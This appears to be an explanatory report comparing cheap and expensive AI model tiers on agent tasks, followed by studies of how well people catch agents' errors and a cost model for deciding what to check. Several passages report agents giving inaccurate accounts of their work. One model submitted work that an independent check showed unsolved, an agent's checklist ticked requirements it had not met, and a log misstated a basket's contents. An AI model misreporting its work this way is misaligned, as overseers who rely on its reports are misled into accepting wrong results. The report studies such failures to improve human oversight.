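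Pass@1, the success rate on single attempts, was 59.8% for Luna, 64.4% for Terra and 75.3% for Sol. Pass^2, the share of tasks solved on both attempts, was 50.6%, 55.2% and 64.4%. Sol leads Luna by 15.5 points on pass@1 and 13.8 on pass^2. A rough calculation, which ignores that the models attempted the same tasks, gives a margin of error of about 12 points for the pass@1 gap, so Sol's lead over Luna is probably real. Terra's lead over Luna is only 4.6 points, well within that margin, and could be due to chance.

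Sol succeeded more often than Terra or Luna, but it was no more repeatable on the tasks it had solved at least once. It solved 75 tasks at least once and 56 of those twice (75%), compared with 48 of 64 for Terra (75%) and 44 of 60 for Luna (73%). After one success, the estimated chance that another attempt at the same task succeeds is pass^2 divided by pass@1. This is about 85% for Luna and 86% for both Terra and Sol, so a single success in this test was similarly weak evidence of reliability for all three tiers.

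Sol could still be more consistent than Luna on the tasks that both can do. Sol's 75 tasks probably include some that are too hard for Luna, and Sol may be less consistent on those than on the rest.

The difference in cost was much larger than the difference in success. Luna's 174 attempts cost $5.20 in total, or about $0.05 per success, while Sol's cost $111.38, or about $0.85 per success. But Luna was slower, averaging 321 seconds per attempt, compared with 289 for Sol and 176 for Terra.

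### Specific rules and general requests to check

Agarwal and Jain noticed that agents often did the hard part of a task and then lost the result. In one task, an agent had to set up a server and leave it running. The agent wrote a working server, confirmed that the server responded, and then finished. But it had started the server inside its own session, so the server shut down when the session ended.

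The researchers built rules for failures like this one into the harness. If the agent tries to finish after starting a server in this way, the harness prompts it to restart the server in a separate session and test it with a later command. Other rules stop the agent from opening a damaged database before copying it, or prompt it to compare a file with the original after making replacements. The rules don't contain the solution to any task.

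To find out whether the content of the rules mattered, the researchers tested Terra under five conditions, or arms. In each arm, Terra made two attempts at each of 14 tasks to which at least one rule applied and 16 to which none did. The table gives the results for the 14 tasks. The last column shows how often the agent took the corrective step the rule was meant to produce, out of the 24 attempts per arm that a program could check for it.

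| What the harness added | Successful attempts, of 28 | Corrective step taken, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 11 |
| The specific rules | 17 | 22 |
| General advice to review the work, at the same moments as the rules | 10 | 13 |
| An instruction to verify the result, on every task | 11 | 14 |
| A request to reconsider the solution, on every task | 12 | 12 |

Terra succeeded on 61% of attempts with the specific rules and on 36% to 43% in the other conditions. Interrupting the agent at the right moment didn't help by itself, and neither did telling it to check its work. On the 16 tasks without a rule, the instruction to check its work may have lowered Terra's success rate, as it succeeded on 16 of 32 attempts with the instruction and on 20 without it.

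The experiment is small. In the comparison that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rules produced a gain of 25 points over general advice given at the same moments, with a 95% interval from 7 to 46. A second method gave a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual threshold. The interval for the gain over the request to reconsider runs from −4 to 43, which includes zero. The effect on the agent's behaviour is clearer than the effect on its success. Only 12 of the 22 attempts with the corrective step succeeded, because a rule can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

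Agarwal and Jain also argue that rules can make up for using a cheaper tier. In their larger experiment, Terra with rules succeeded on 20 of 28 attempts at the 14 tasks, while Sol without rules succeeded on 18 and cost about twice as much. The interval for the difference is −21 to 36 points, so the result doesn't show that Terra with rules is better. The comparison also favours Terra, because they developed its rules by studying its failures on the same set of tasks. With its own rules, Sol succeeded on 24 of the 28 attempts.

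Across all 87 tasks, rules raised pass^2 by 3.4 points for Luna, 5.7 for Terra and 9.2 for Sol, so the gap between Luna and Sol grew from about 14 points to 20. But each model had a different set of rules, and Sol's rules raised its costs by 48%. Each model's rise in pass@1 could be due to chance.

Both researchers co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that applies the rules. They published the rules and the result of every attempt, which makes their claims easier to check. But they tested the rules on the kind of tasks used to develop them, so a buyer can't assume the same gain on other work.

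### Knowing when to stop

In *DMAIC-Bench*, agents carry out quality-improvement projects for factories and similar businesses. Correct solutions average six analyses and about three decisions that depend on earlier results. Some results require the agent to stop or take a different route.

One project concerns circuit boards that inspectors accept or reject by eye. The agent must first check whether the inspectors' decisions agree with an answer key. In one version, agreement is still too low after the company has rewritten its criteria. The project should end there, because unreliable inspections produce an unreliable reject rate. All 13 models tested calculated the agreement correctly but still went on to analyse the reject rate.

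The same thing happened throughout the benchmark. Models continued 92% of the time when that was right, but stopped or changed route only 19% of the time when the results ruled out continuing. GPT-5.6 Luna did best at stopping or changing route, at 25% against 21% for Sol, so paying for the larger model didn't solve the problem. Luna was worse when it should have continued, doing so 81% of the time compared with Sol's 94%.

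With the original instructions, the three models were about equally bad at deciding when to stop or change route. A difference between tiers appeared when the researchers added a paragraph saying that a justified early stop counts as finishing the task. Luna's score on these decisions rose from 25% to 27%, Sol's from 21% to 38%, and that of the newer GPT-6 Astra from 23% to 79%. Astra also began to stop when it should have gone on, and its score on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%.

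The larger model didn't always have the better overall score. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over three attempts at 97 tasks. Sol scored 0.649 and Luna 0.564. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3-Flash, and Qwen3.8-max slightly higher than Qwen3.8-flash. But DeepSeek V4 Flash (0.599) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.592) effectively tied. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored 0.599, ahead of the more expensive Fable 5.1 (0.557) and Opus 5 (0.542).

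The scoring method may explain much of the Claude result. It takes marks off for analyses that the correct solution doesn't need, and Opus and Fable ran more of those than Sonnet did. On the circuit-board project, Opus ran eight unnecessary analyses, Fable six and Sonnet four. An employer may or may not consider the extra work wasteful.

The scorer also counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the final report warns the reader not to rely on it. Experts read reports from 32 decisions where the agent had wrongly continued. In 17, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended something the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, it left out the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. The automatic scores therefore overstate how often a manager would be misled, although more than half of the reports were still bad.

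The Claude models rank differently when attempts are repeated. Sonnet made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts on 34 tasks, compared with 28 each for Opus and Fable. Sonnet and Opus did so in all three attempts on 20 tasks each, and Fable on 23. The larger Claude models therefore solved fewer tasks but repeated a larger share of their successes. With DeepSeek, the flash model repeated a larger share, 20 of 31 tasks compared with 14 of 27 for the pro model. These counts are small, and Luna, Terra and Sol had even results on Terminal-Bench, so a buyer has no reason to assume that either tier is more repeatable.

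The researchers also wrote 16 tasks on genetics. In the version that spelled out the rules, the models were much better at stopping than in the factory projects, and the gap between tiers was wider. Luna correctly decided not to continue in 17 of 24 cases, while Sol and Astra did so in 22 or 23. The tasks also differed in subject and other details, so clearer rules may not be the whole reason. Still, instructions so unhelpful that every model fails can hide a difference between tiers.

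### Keeping to a plan or procedure

Businesses often give an agent a written procedure, like the hotel's rule that the guest must agree to the price before the booking changes. The evidence on how well agents follow such procedures is useful, but we can learn little from it about differences between tiers.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix faults in real software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, change the code and test the change. The researchers checked whether each agent went through all the phases in order, without adding others.

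Size was a poor predictor of how well the four models complied. Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter model specialised in programming, consistently followed the phases in order but often added extra ones. DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger, complied least. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the fault. The models are of different kinds and come from three companies, so training rather than size could explain the differences.

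Agents followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the fault, and removing the plan lowered success. Adding early phases, such as running the existing tests before starting, could also lower success, especially when they didn't fit the way the model normally worked. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Repeating the standard plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results.

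Compliance with the plan was 13% lower on average on a second, harder set of software faults. If agents lose track of the plan more often on hard work, a model that follows plans better should have a larger lead there. The study doesn't show that pro models follow plans better.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents running on three small or fast models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) followed plans they had written themselves. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

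On a set of website tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to its longer plans less often. It kept to 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps, 31% of those with six or seven, and 10% of those with eight to ten. An agent that kept to each step 90% of the time would complete 73% of three-step plans and 39% of nine-step plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell much more steeply, perhaps because harder tasks lead to longer plans.

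An agent that departs from its plan may still succeed, and sometimes it should change course. But success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software faults when the researchers built the plan's structure into the harness. Some of the gain on household tasks may come from extra attempts, because the best structure for them had the agent carry out several plans and keep the most promising result. The researchers didn't include a pro model, so they couldn't test whether one would need this help less.

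*MANTRA* (2026) ran six models five times each on 285 tasks with written procedures, and none reached very high compliance. Every model did worse on the tasks based on τ-bench, a customer-service test, than on the others, even though the τ-bench tasks had shorter manuals and fewer tools. The researchers think this is because those tools are more complicated to use. They also counted how often agents changed a record too early, which at the hotel would mean moving a booking before the guest agrees. A fairly small version of Qwen3.6 never did this in the airline and shop tasks, and it was the best model on both.

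Early results on business procedures were much worse. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,800 tasks based on procedures for jobs such as registering patients and inspecting aircraft. Two common agent designs had average success rates of 27% and 48%. When the agents had many more tools than they needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time. The models tested are long out of date, but the 21-point difference between the two designs is larger than the gap between Luna and Sol on Terminal-Bench.

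### Secure code

A flash model can also fall behind on tasks with a single answer. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to write short functions for 119 tasks in five programming languages, and collected 100 answers per task from each model. One set of tests checked whether the code worked, and another checked whether it withstood attacks. The instructions to the models didn't mention security.

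The researchers measured how often code worked but failed the security test, a defect that ordinary tests won't catch. Among the newest models in the study, this happened in 13% of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and about 19% from Luna.

One paper compared 11 pairs of flagship and compact models, its terms for the pro and flash tiers. It compared each pair twice, once on a single answer and once on the best of 50, for a total of 22 comparisons. In 13 of these, the difference was not statistically significant. In eight of the other nine, the compact model was significantly worse.

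The eight-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparisons overlap, with each pair appearing twice. With 22 tests at the usual threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if there were no real differences. The results suggest that compact models tend to write less secure code, but the difference is often too small to detect with 119 tasks.

The one significant exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, which produced working but insecure code about five percentage points less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released this Flash model in August 2026 and the Pro model in February, so the comparison mixes tier with generation. It's still useful to a customer choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that Google's smaller models are safer than larger ones of the same age.

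The share of answers that work but are insecure can also hide a difference between tiers. GLM 4.7 Flash had almost the same share as GLM 4.7, because its answers worked less often and were secure less often by similar amounts. The share of answers that are both working and secure is therefore more useful to a buyer.

Some defects are common in both tiers. Nearly every model in the study wrote code that logged users' text without first removing line breaks, which lets an attacker add false log entries. Moving to a newer flash model can also reduce security. Luna was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 categories of weakness that the researchers examined closely.

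### Medical questions as a single-step contrast

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. Each question required a single answer, with no tools or chain of actions. The larger models scored 8.7 points higher on average.

The gap was 13.4 points on a set of detailed patient cases but only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, where the model reads the summary of a study and answers yes, no or maybe. All the models scored between 75% and 82% on PubMedQA, about the same as human experts. The summary supplies most of what the model needs, so more medical knowledge may not help much.

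Many of the pairs aren't tiers in the sense used here. In the OpenAI pair, the smaller model is the free GPT-OSS 20B and the larger is Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in its generation. Meta's pair consists of an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 and a much larger one from 2025. Such pairs probably make the average gap wider than a customer would find between two current tiers.

DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro are the closest match to a flash and a pro tier. Going by the published accuracies, each answered 2,671 of the 3,076 questions correctly. Answering all the questions cost $7.60 with Pro and $0.84 with Flash. Pro has more than five times as many parameters by Nananukul and Kejriwal's own figures, although they suggest that the results are close because Flash is built for speed and isn't substantially smaller.

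The researchers also removed the answer choices from the three question sets where that was possible, so the models had to produce the answer themselves. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The gap between smaller and larger models grew from 10.1 points to 13.4 on average, and it grew for all six providers. The researchers conclude that multiple-choice tests make small models look closer to large ones than they are.

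For a buyer who counts wrong answers, the larger models' advantage grew when the questions became harder. In log-odds, however, the average scores imply that it shrank, from about 0.7 to 0.5.

### Weighing the pattern against the exceptions

The table lists the main figures. A positive lead means the pro model did better. In the rows for insecure code, a lower percentage is better.

| Source | Task and models | Flash | Pro | Pro model's lead |
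|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan | Database queries, level 1, average of three pairs | 96% | 96% | 0 points |
| McMillan | Database queries, level 5, average of three pairs | 39% | 64% | 25 points |
| Agarwal and Jain | Command-line tasks, pass@1, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 59.8% | 75.3% | 15.5 points |
| Agarwal and Jain | The same, pass^2 | 50.6% | 64.4% | 13.8 points |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | Factory projects, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 0.564 | 0.649 | 0.085 |
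| *DMAIC-Bench* | Factory projects, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 0.599 | 0.592 | −0.007 |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | Factory projects, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | 0.599 | 0.542 | −0.057 |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Working but insecure code, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 19% | 13% | 6 points |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Working but insecure code, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 23% | 28% | −5 points |
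| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Medical questions, average of six pairs | 77.2% | 85.9% | 8.7 points |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | PubMedQA only, average of six pairs | 77.2% | 78.5% | 1.3 points |

Only the database study directly tests whether the gap grows with complexity. The gap grew strongly for two of three providers, which is consistent with small differences building up over many steps. Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence. The gap on command-line tasks is larger than the average gap on medical questions, but those studies also tested different models. The 13.4-point gap on patient cases shows that a gap can be large without many steps, because a smaller model may know less.

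Most of the exceptions have a possible explanation. The small OpenAI gap at level 5 may be due to chance, the Gemini result for secure code compares different generations, and *DMAIC-Bench* penalises Opus for extra work. A faulty setting may explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's large lead over Opus 4.6 on business tasks in the test by Li and colleagues. But the results that fit the pattern need the same scrutiny. The database study has just as few questions for the Claude and Gemini models as for the OpenAI ones, and it ran each question only once per set-up.

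DeepSeek is the clearest exception because its V4 Flash and Pro models come from the same generation, yet they tie on both the factory projects and the medical questions. In the secure-code study, Flash wrote working code almost as often as Pro but left it insecure about six points more often. A buyer who measured only whether DeepSeek's models finished the work could easily conclude that the tiers were interchangeable.

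None of the studies in the table tests current models at several levels of complexity with repeated runs. It is therefore reasonable to think that the gap between tiers usually grows with complexity, but this is far from settled. The gap also varies too much between providers for a buyer to use a figure measured on another pair of models.

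## How well people catch errors

The surveys don't show how many errors people catch when they check. Experiments can measure how often people find a known error, and records of code review show how checking changes as the amount of AI work grows.

### Three ways to check a booking change

Suppose the hotel's agent has moved a guest's booking and charged her €60, leaving out the €40 fee. The manager can check the process by reading the agent's plan or its log of tool calls, check the output by reading the confirmation, or test the result by comparing it with an answer that didn't come from the agent.

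| Kind of check | What the manager does | What she can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Reads the log | The agent changed the booking before the guest agreed | A wrong amount after a series of sensible-looking steps |
| Output | Reads the confirmation | A misspelt name or a missing date | The missing fee |
| Result | Works out the amount from the policy and compares it with the payment record | The missing fee | Any mistake she didn't think to test for |

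A model can submit work without solving the task. In a test of four models on 50 programming tasks, described in Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of them according to an independent check.

### Programmers and planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on silent defects. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each worked on six short programming tasks. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They also had a set of supplied tests, which they knew covered only basic functions.

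The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a visible failure that the supplied tests caught, and in the remaining two it passed the tests but had a silent defect. One silent defect was in code that added up each member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

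Participants readily noticed the visible failures, since they couldn't finish a task until the tests passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager couldn't use these ratings to decide which work to check again.

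Few of the misses came from doing no checking at all. The table shows how far participants got.

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, for a total of 28. In 23 tasks their checks stayed generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. One participant assumed the code was correct because it passed the tests. Another noticed that the example never mixed capital and small letters, tried mixing them, and found the defect.

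The 39% detection rate depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, so it isn't a general rate. Nine of 12 people found the refund error, but only one noticed that the code merged two classes when the second began just as the first ended.

Programming skill probably mattered too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

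People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking works.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The feedback may have helped, though some of the improvement could have come from practice. In the second round, participants' checks more often addressed the right requirement and they interpreted the evidence better, but they were no more likely to check beyond the supplied tests.

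A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

### Judging tests that an AI wrote

A test is useful only if its expected answer is right, and people often can't tell whether it is. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) report an experiment in which 86 Python programmers each saw ten short functions. Every function came with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states something that must be true of the result. Half of the assertions were wrong.

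The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence averaged about four out of five in both cases. Written explanations of the assertions didn't help overall. People judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and were more confident with poor explanations than with none.

This is a problem for anyone who asks an agent to test its own work. *Position*, an essay on coding agents (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), argues that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The user then has to check the tests as well. If the hotel's agent has overlooked the late-change fee, a test it writes may well expect €60 too.

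### Reading the agent's log

Many agents show a log of their steps so that users can follow the process. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

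Other errors were just as easy to overlook. An agent collecting tuna recipes often failed to scroll down to the relevant part of the page. In a food order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket when there were two. The errors people missed were mostly small assumptions and omissions within a sensible procedure.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

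That suggests a flowchart can make a bad answer more convincing, but each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference could be due to the tasks. The checklist also took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log. Each requirement had a mark showing whether the agent had met it and a link to the relevant step or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

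| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that they rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary log. Their accuracy was slightly higher only because they rejected correct answers twice with the ordinary log and never with the new display.

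People were probably faster because the links and highlights took them straight to the evidence. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had based the checklist on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect that those ticks added to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts that were clearly right or wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. And they couldn't easily tell whether the agent had overlooked a better source, because a log records only what the agent did.

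With 12 participants, even the gain in speed is uncertain, since its 95% interval is consistent with no change. The interval for the rise in false confidence barely excludes zero. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which an employee with 50 results to check wouldn't have time to do, and this may have hidden some benefit of the new display.

### Which check finds a silent defect

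Testing the result is the best of the three if the test addresses a specific requirement and the expected answer comes from somewhere other than the agent. In the experiment with planted defects, participants fixed 26 of 35 defects when they had produced evidence that could reveal the problem, and 2 of 36 when they hadn't.

This comparison makes testing look more effective than it is. The people who knew what to test may have been better programmers, and some may have found the defect by reading the code. Participants had the most trouble deciding what to test. Of the 43 misses, 34 occurred because the participant never produced evidence that revealed the defect, five because they misread the evidence, and four because they recognised the defect but didn't fix it.

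The hotel manager would therefore do better to recalculate one charge from the written policy than to read ten confirmations. She still needs the log to see whether the agent asked the guest before changing the booking.

Tests also miss whatever nobody wrote a test for. In a study of coding agents in *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), one agent's code passed every valid test for the requested feature but left out web and mobile changes that were in the developer's approved plan.

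Felder and colleagues studied a process check in which a developer reviews the agent's plan before any work begins. Six of the ten practitioners they interviewed skimmed plans, limited their time on them or let them through. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

The researchers then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions and success criteria and lets developers comment on each one. Sixteen developers used both this tool and the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with the tool and six times in the ordinary mode. Of the requests that the researchers could trace and assess, agents carried out 31 of 33 made with the tool and 11 of 18 made in the ordinary mode.

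This took more than twice as long, averaging 18.0 minutes per plan instead of 8.2. Developers felt more in control with the tool, but it did not significantly improve their scores on a quiz about the plan and the code. The study had no planted errors, so it can't show whether developers would have caught more of them with the tool.

### How much checking people do at work

Felder and colleagues cite a finding that programmers spend 22.4% of session time on verification. The figure comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), in which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recorded 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot. That version suggested code as the programmer typed. The tasks took about 12 minutes on average, and participants then watched a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing at each point.

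The figure is a poor guide to how much time it takes to check an agent's work. It covers time spent thinking about a suggestion, which is often only one or a few lines long, while an agent that works alone for an hour leaves far more to check at once. It also excludes time spent running and debugging code, which was labeled separately. The figure varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

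In the same recordings, programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and planned to check it later, which works only if they come back to it. They later edited 53% of those suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked before accepting.

There is better evidence on how people's reviews change as they see more agent-written work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over about seven months, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

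In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than well-founded trust does, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

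Better code deserves approval more often and needs fewer comments, so both trends would also appear if the agents had improved. All the main agents in the data received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The results show that people scrutinised agents' work less, but not that they missed more errors.

### When output grows faster than review

Even careful reviewers can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double output per engineer with AI. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

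| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total roughly tripled, these shares imply about nine times as many pull requests with no human review. The number with a written human comment still rose by about two thirds. The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

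Reviewers at this company were no more lenient with AI-written code. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval than other changes by the same author in the same month. They were also no less likely to get a human review. The loss of scrutiny seems to have come from the volume of work rather than the growing leniency that Yu and colleagues describe.

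The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which He and colleagues reasonably take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers can reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so the share could stay flat while unnoticed defects build up.

Studies of public projects report different review rates for AI-assisted changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code collections from AI developers and other organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. In the projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI closed without explicit review.

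### Whether the tier affects checking

None of these studies compares how well people check output from a flash model and a pro model. In the experiment with planted defects, the researchers chose the errors themselves. The company's records don't show which model a developer used.

People could be better or worse at catching a pro model's errors than a flash model's. If one correct result is enough to undo the alertness that follows a visible failure, a pro model's long runs of good work could leave people unprepared for its rarer mistakes. But a flash model that fails more often gives reviewers more to correct, and overloaded reviewers may check each result less closely.

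Nearly all the evidence also comes from programming, where checking is often easier, so hotel staff may catch a smaller share of errors than these studies found. The manager could test this by giving staff a mix of results from both tiers on the same booking tasks, with the model names removed, and counting how many known errors they miss.

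## Choosing a tier and deciding what to check

A buyer who knows how often each tier succeeds, and what share of the failures staff catch, can work out the expected cost of each combination of tier and amount of checking. That cost includes the price of the run, staff time and the damage from mistakes. The best choice for a given kind of task is the combination with the lowest expected cost.

### The expected cost of a task

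When someone checks the result, the expected cost of a task is

run cost + checking cost + (1 − p) × [d × repair cost + (1 − d) × loss from a missed error]

where p is the success rate and d is the share of errors that the check finds. Without a check, the expected cost is the run cost plus (1 − p) × the loss.

This example uses invented values. A run costs $0.10 with the flash model and $1 with the pro model. A check costs $10 and finds 60% of errors. Repairing an error costs $30, and missing one costs $200. The run costs are plausible, since coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026) cost about $0.35 each with Gemini 3 Flash and $1.90 with GPT-5.4.

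Both models succeed on 98% of simple tasks. On complex tasks, the flash model succeeds 70% of the time and the pro model 85%. Using the flash model for a complex task and checking the result therefore costs an average of $0.10 + $10 + 0.30 × (0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × $200) = $39.50.

| | Flash, unchecked | Flash, checked | Pro, unchecked | Pro, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task | $4.10 | $12.06 | $5.00 | $12.96 |
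| Complex task | $60.10 | $39.50 | $31.00 | $25.70 |

Running the model is the smallest part of every cost in the table. On checked complex tasks, the pro model costs $0.90 more to run but reduces the cost of errors by $14.70.

On simple tasks, the unchecked flash model is cheapest only because the two models' success rates are equal. The pro model would make up for its extra cost of $0.90 a task if it succeeded 0.45 percentage points more often. Detecting a gap that small would take nearly 3,900 tasks by Miller's formula, using the earlier standard deviation of 0.10 for simple tasks. A hotel will therefore rarely know which tier is cheaper on simple tasks, but it would lose little by guessing wrong. With a one-point gap, for example, the pro model would be cheaper by $1.10 a task.

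The buyer should also consider doing the work by hand. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes that option in a similar formula, where a worker who finds an error redoes the task. If the hotel's $30 repair means redoing the job, and staff rarely get it wrong, then giving complex tasks to the flash model costs more than having staff do them, and using the pro model with checking saves only $4.30.

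### When checking pays

Each error that the check finds becomes a $30 repair instead of a $200 loss, which saves $170. Checking therefore pays when the failure rate is high enough that

1 − p > checking cost ÷ [d × (loss − repair cost)] = 10 ÷ (0.6 × 170) = 9.8%

The run cost cancels out, so both tiers have the same threshold if staff catch the same share of errors from each. The next table shows how the threshold changes with the other values.

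| Share of errors found | Missed error costs $50 | Missed error costs $200 | Missed error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never pays | 20% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 83% | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 56% | 6.5% | 1.1% |

If a missed error costs $1,000, even simple tasks with a 2% failure rate are worth checking, provided the check finds 60% of errors. A weak check raises the failure rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. In the experiment with planted defects, programmers fixed 39% of the silent ones. At that rate, the threshold rises to about 15%, which is the pro model's failure rate on complex tasks, so checking its work on those tasks saves nothing. Checking the flash model's work still saves about $10 a task.

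The loss from a missed error is usually the hardest value to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call it the price of error and estimate it for a medical diagnosis. They multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by a roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so a hospital should use a much higher figure.

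Individual losses can also differ widely from the average. A missed €40 fee costs the hotel little more than the $30 repair, so only a very high failure rate would justify a $10 check for that mistake alone. The hotel could still check every change in a busy week, when a lost room is hard to replace, and few of the other changes.

### Sorting tasks before they run

Suppose the hotel gets nine simple requests for each complex one. With the same invented values, these are the average costs per request:

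| Arrangement | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Flash for everything, no checks | $9.70 |
| Flash for everything, complex tasks checked | $7.64 |
| Pro for everything, no checks | $7.60 |
| Pro for everything, complex tasks checked | $7.07 |
| Flash for simple tasks, pro with a check for complex ones | $6.26 |

Using the pro tier for everything avoids having to sort tasks and is a reasonable default when errors have serious consequences, but the most expensive model isn't always the best. In the robotics tests in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 64%, while Opus 5 scored 81% and Opus 5.5 scored 77%, each at less than half the cost.

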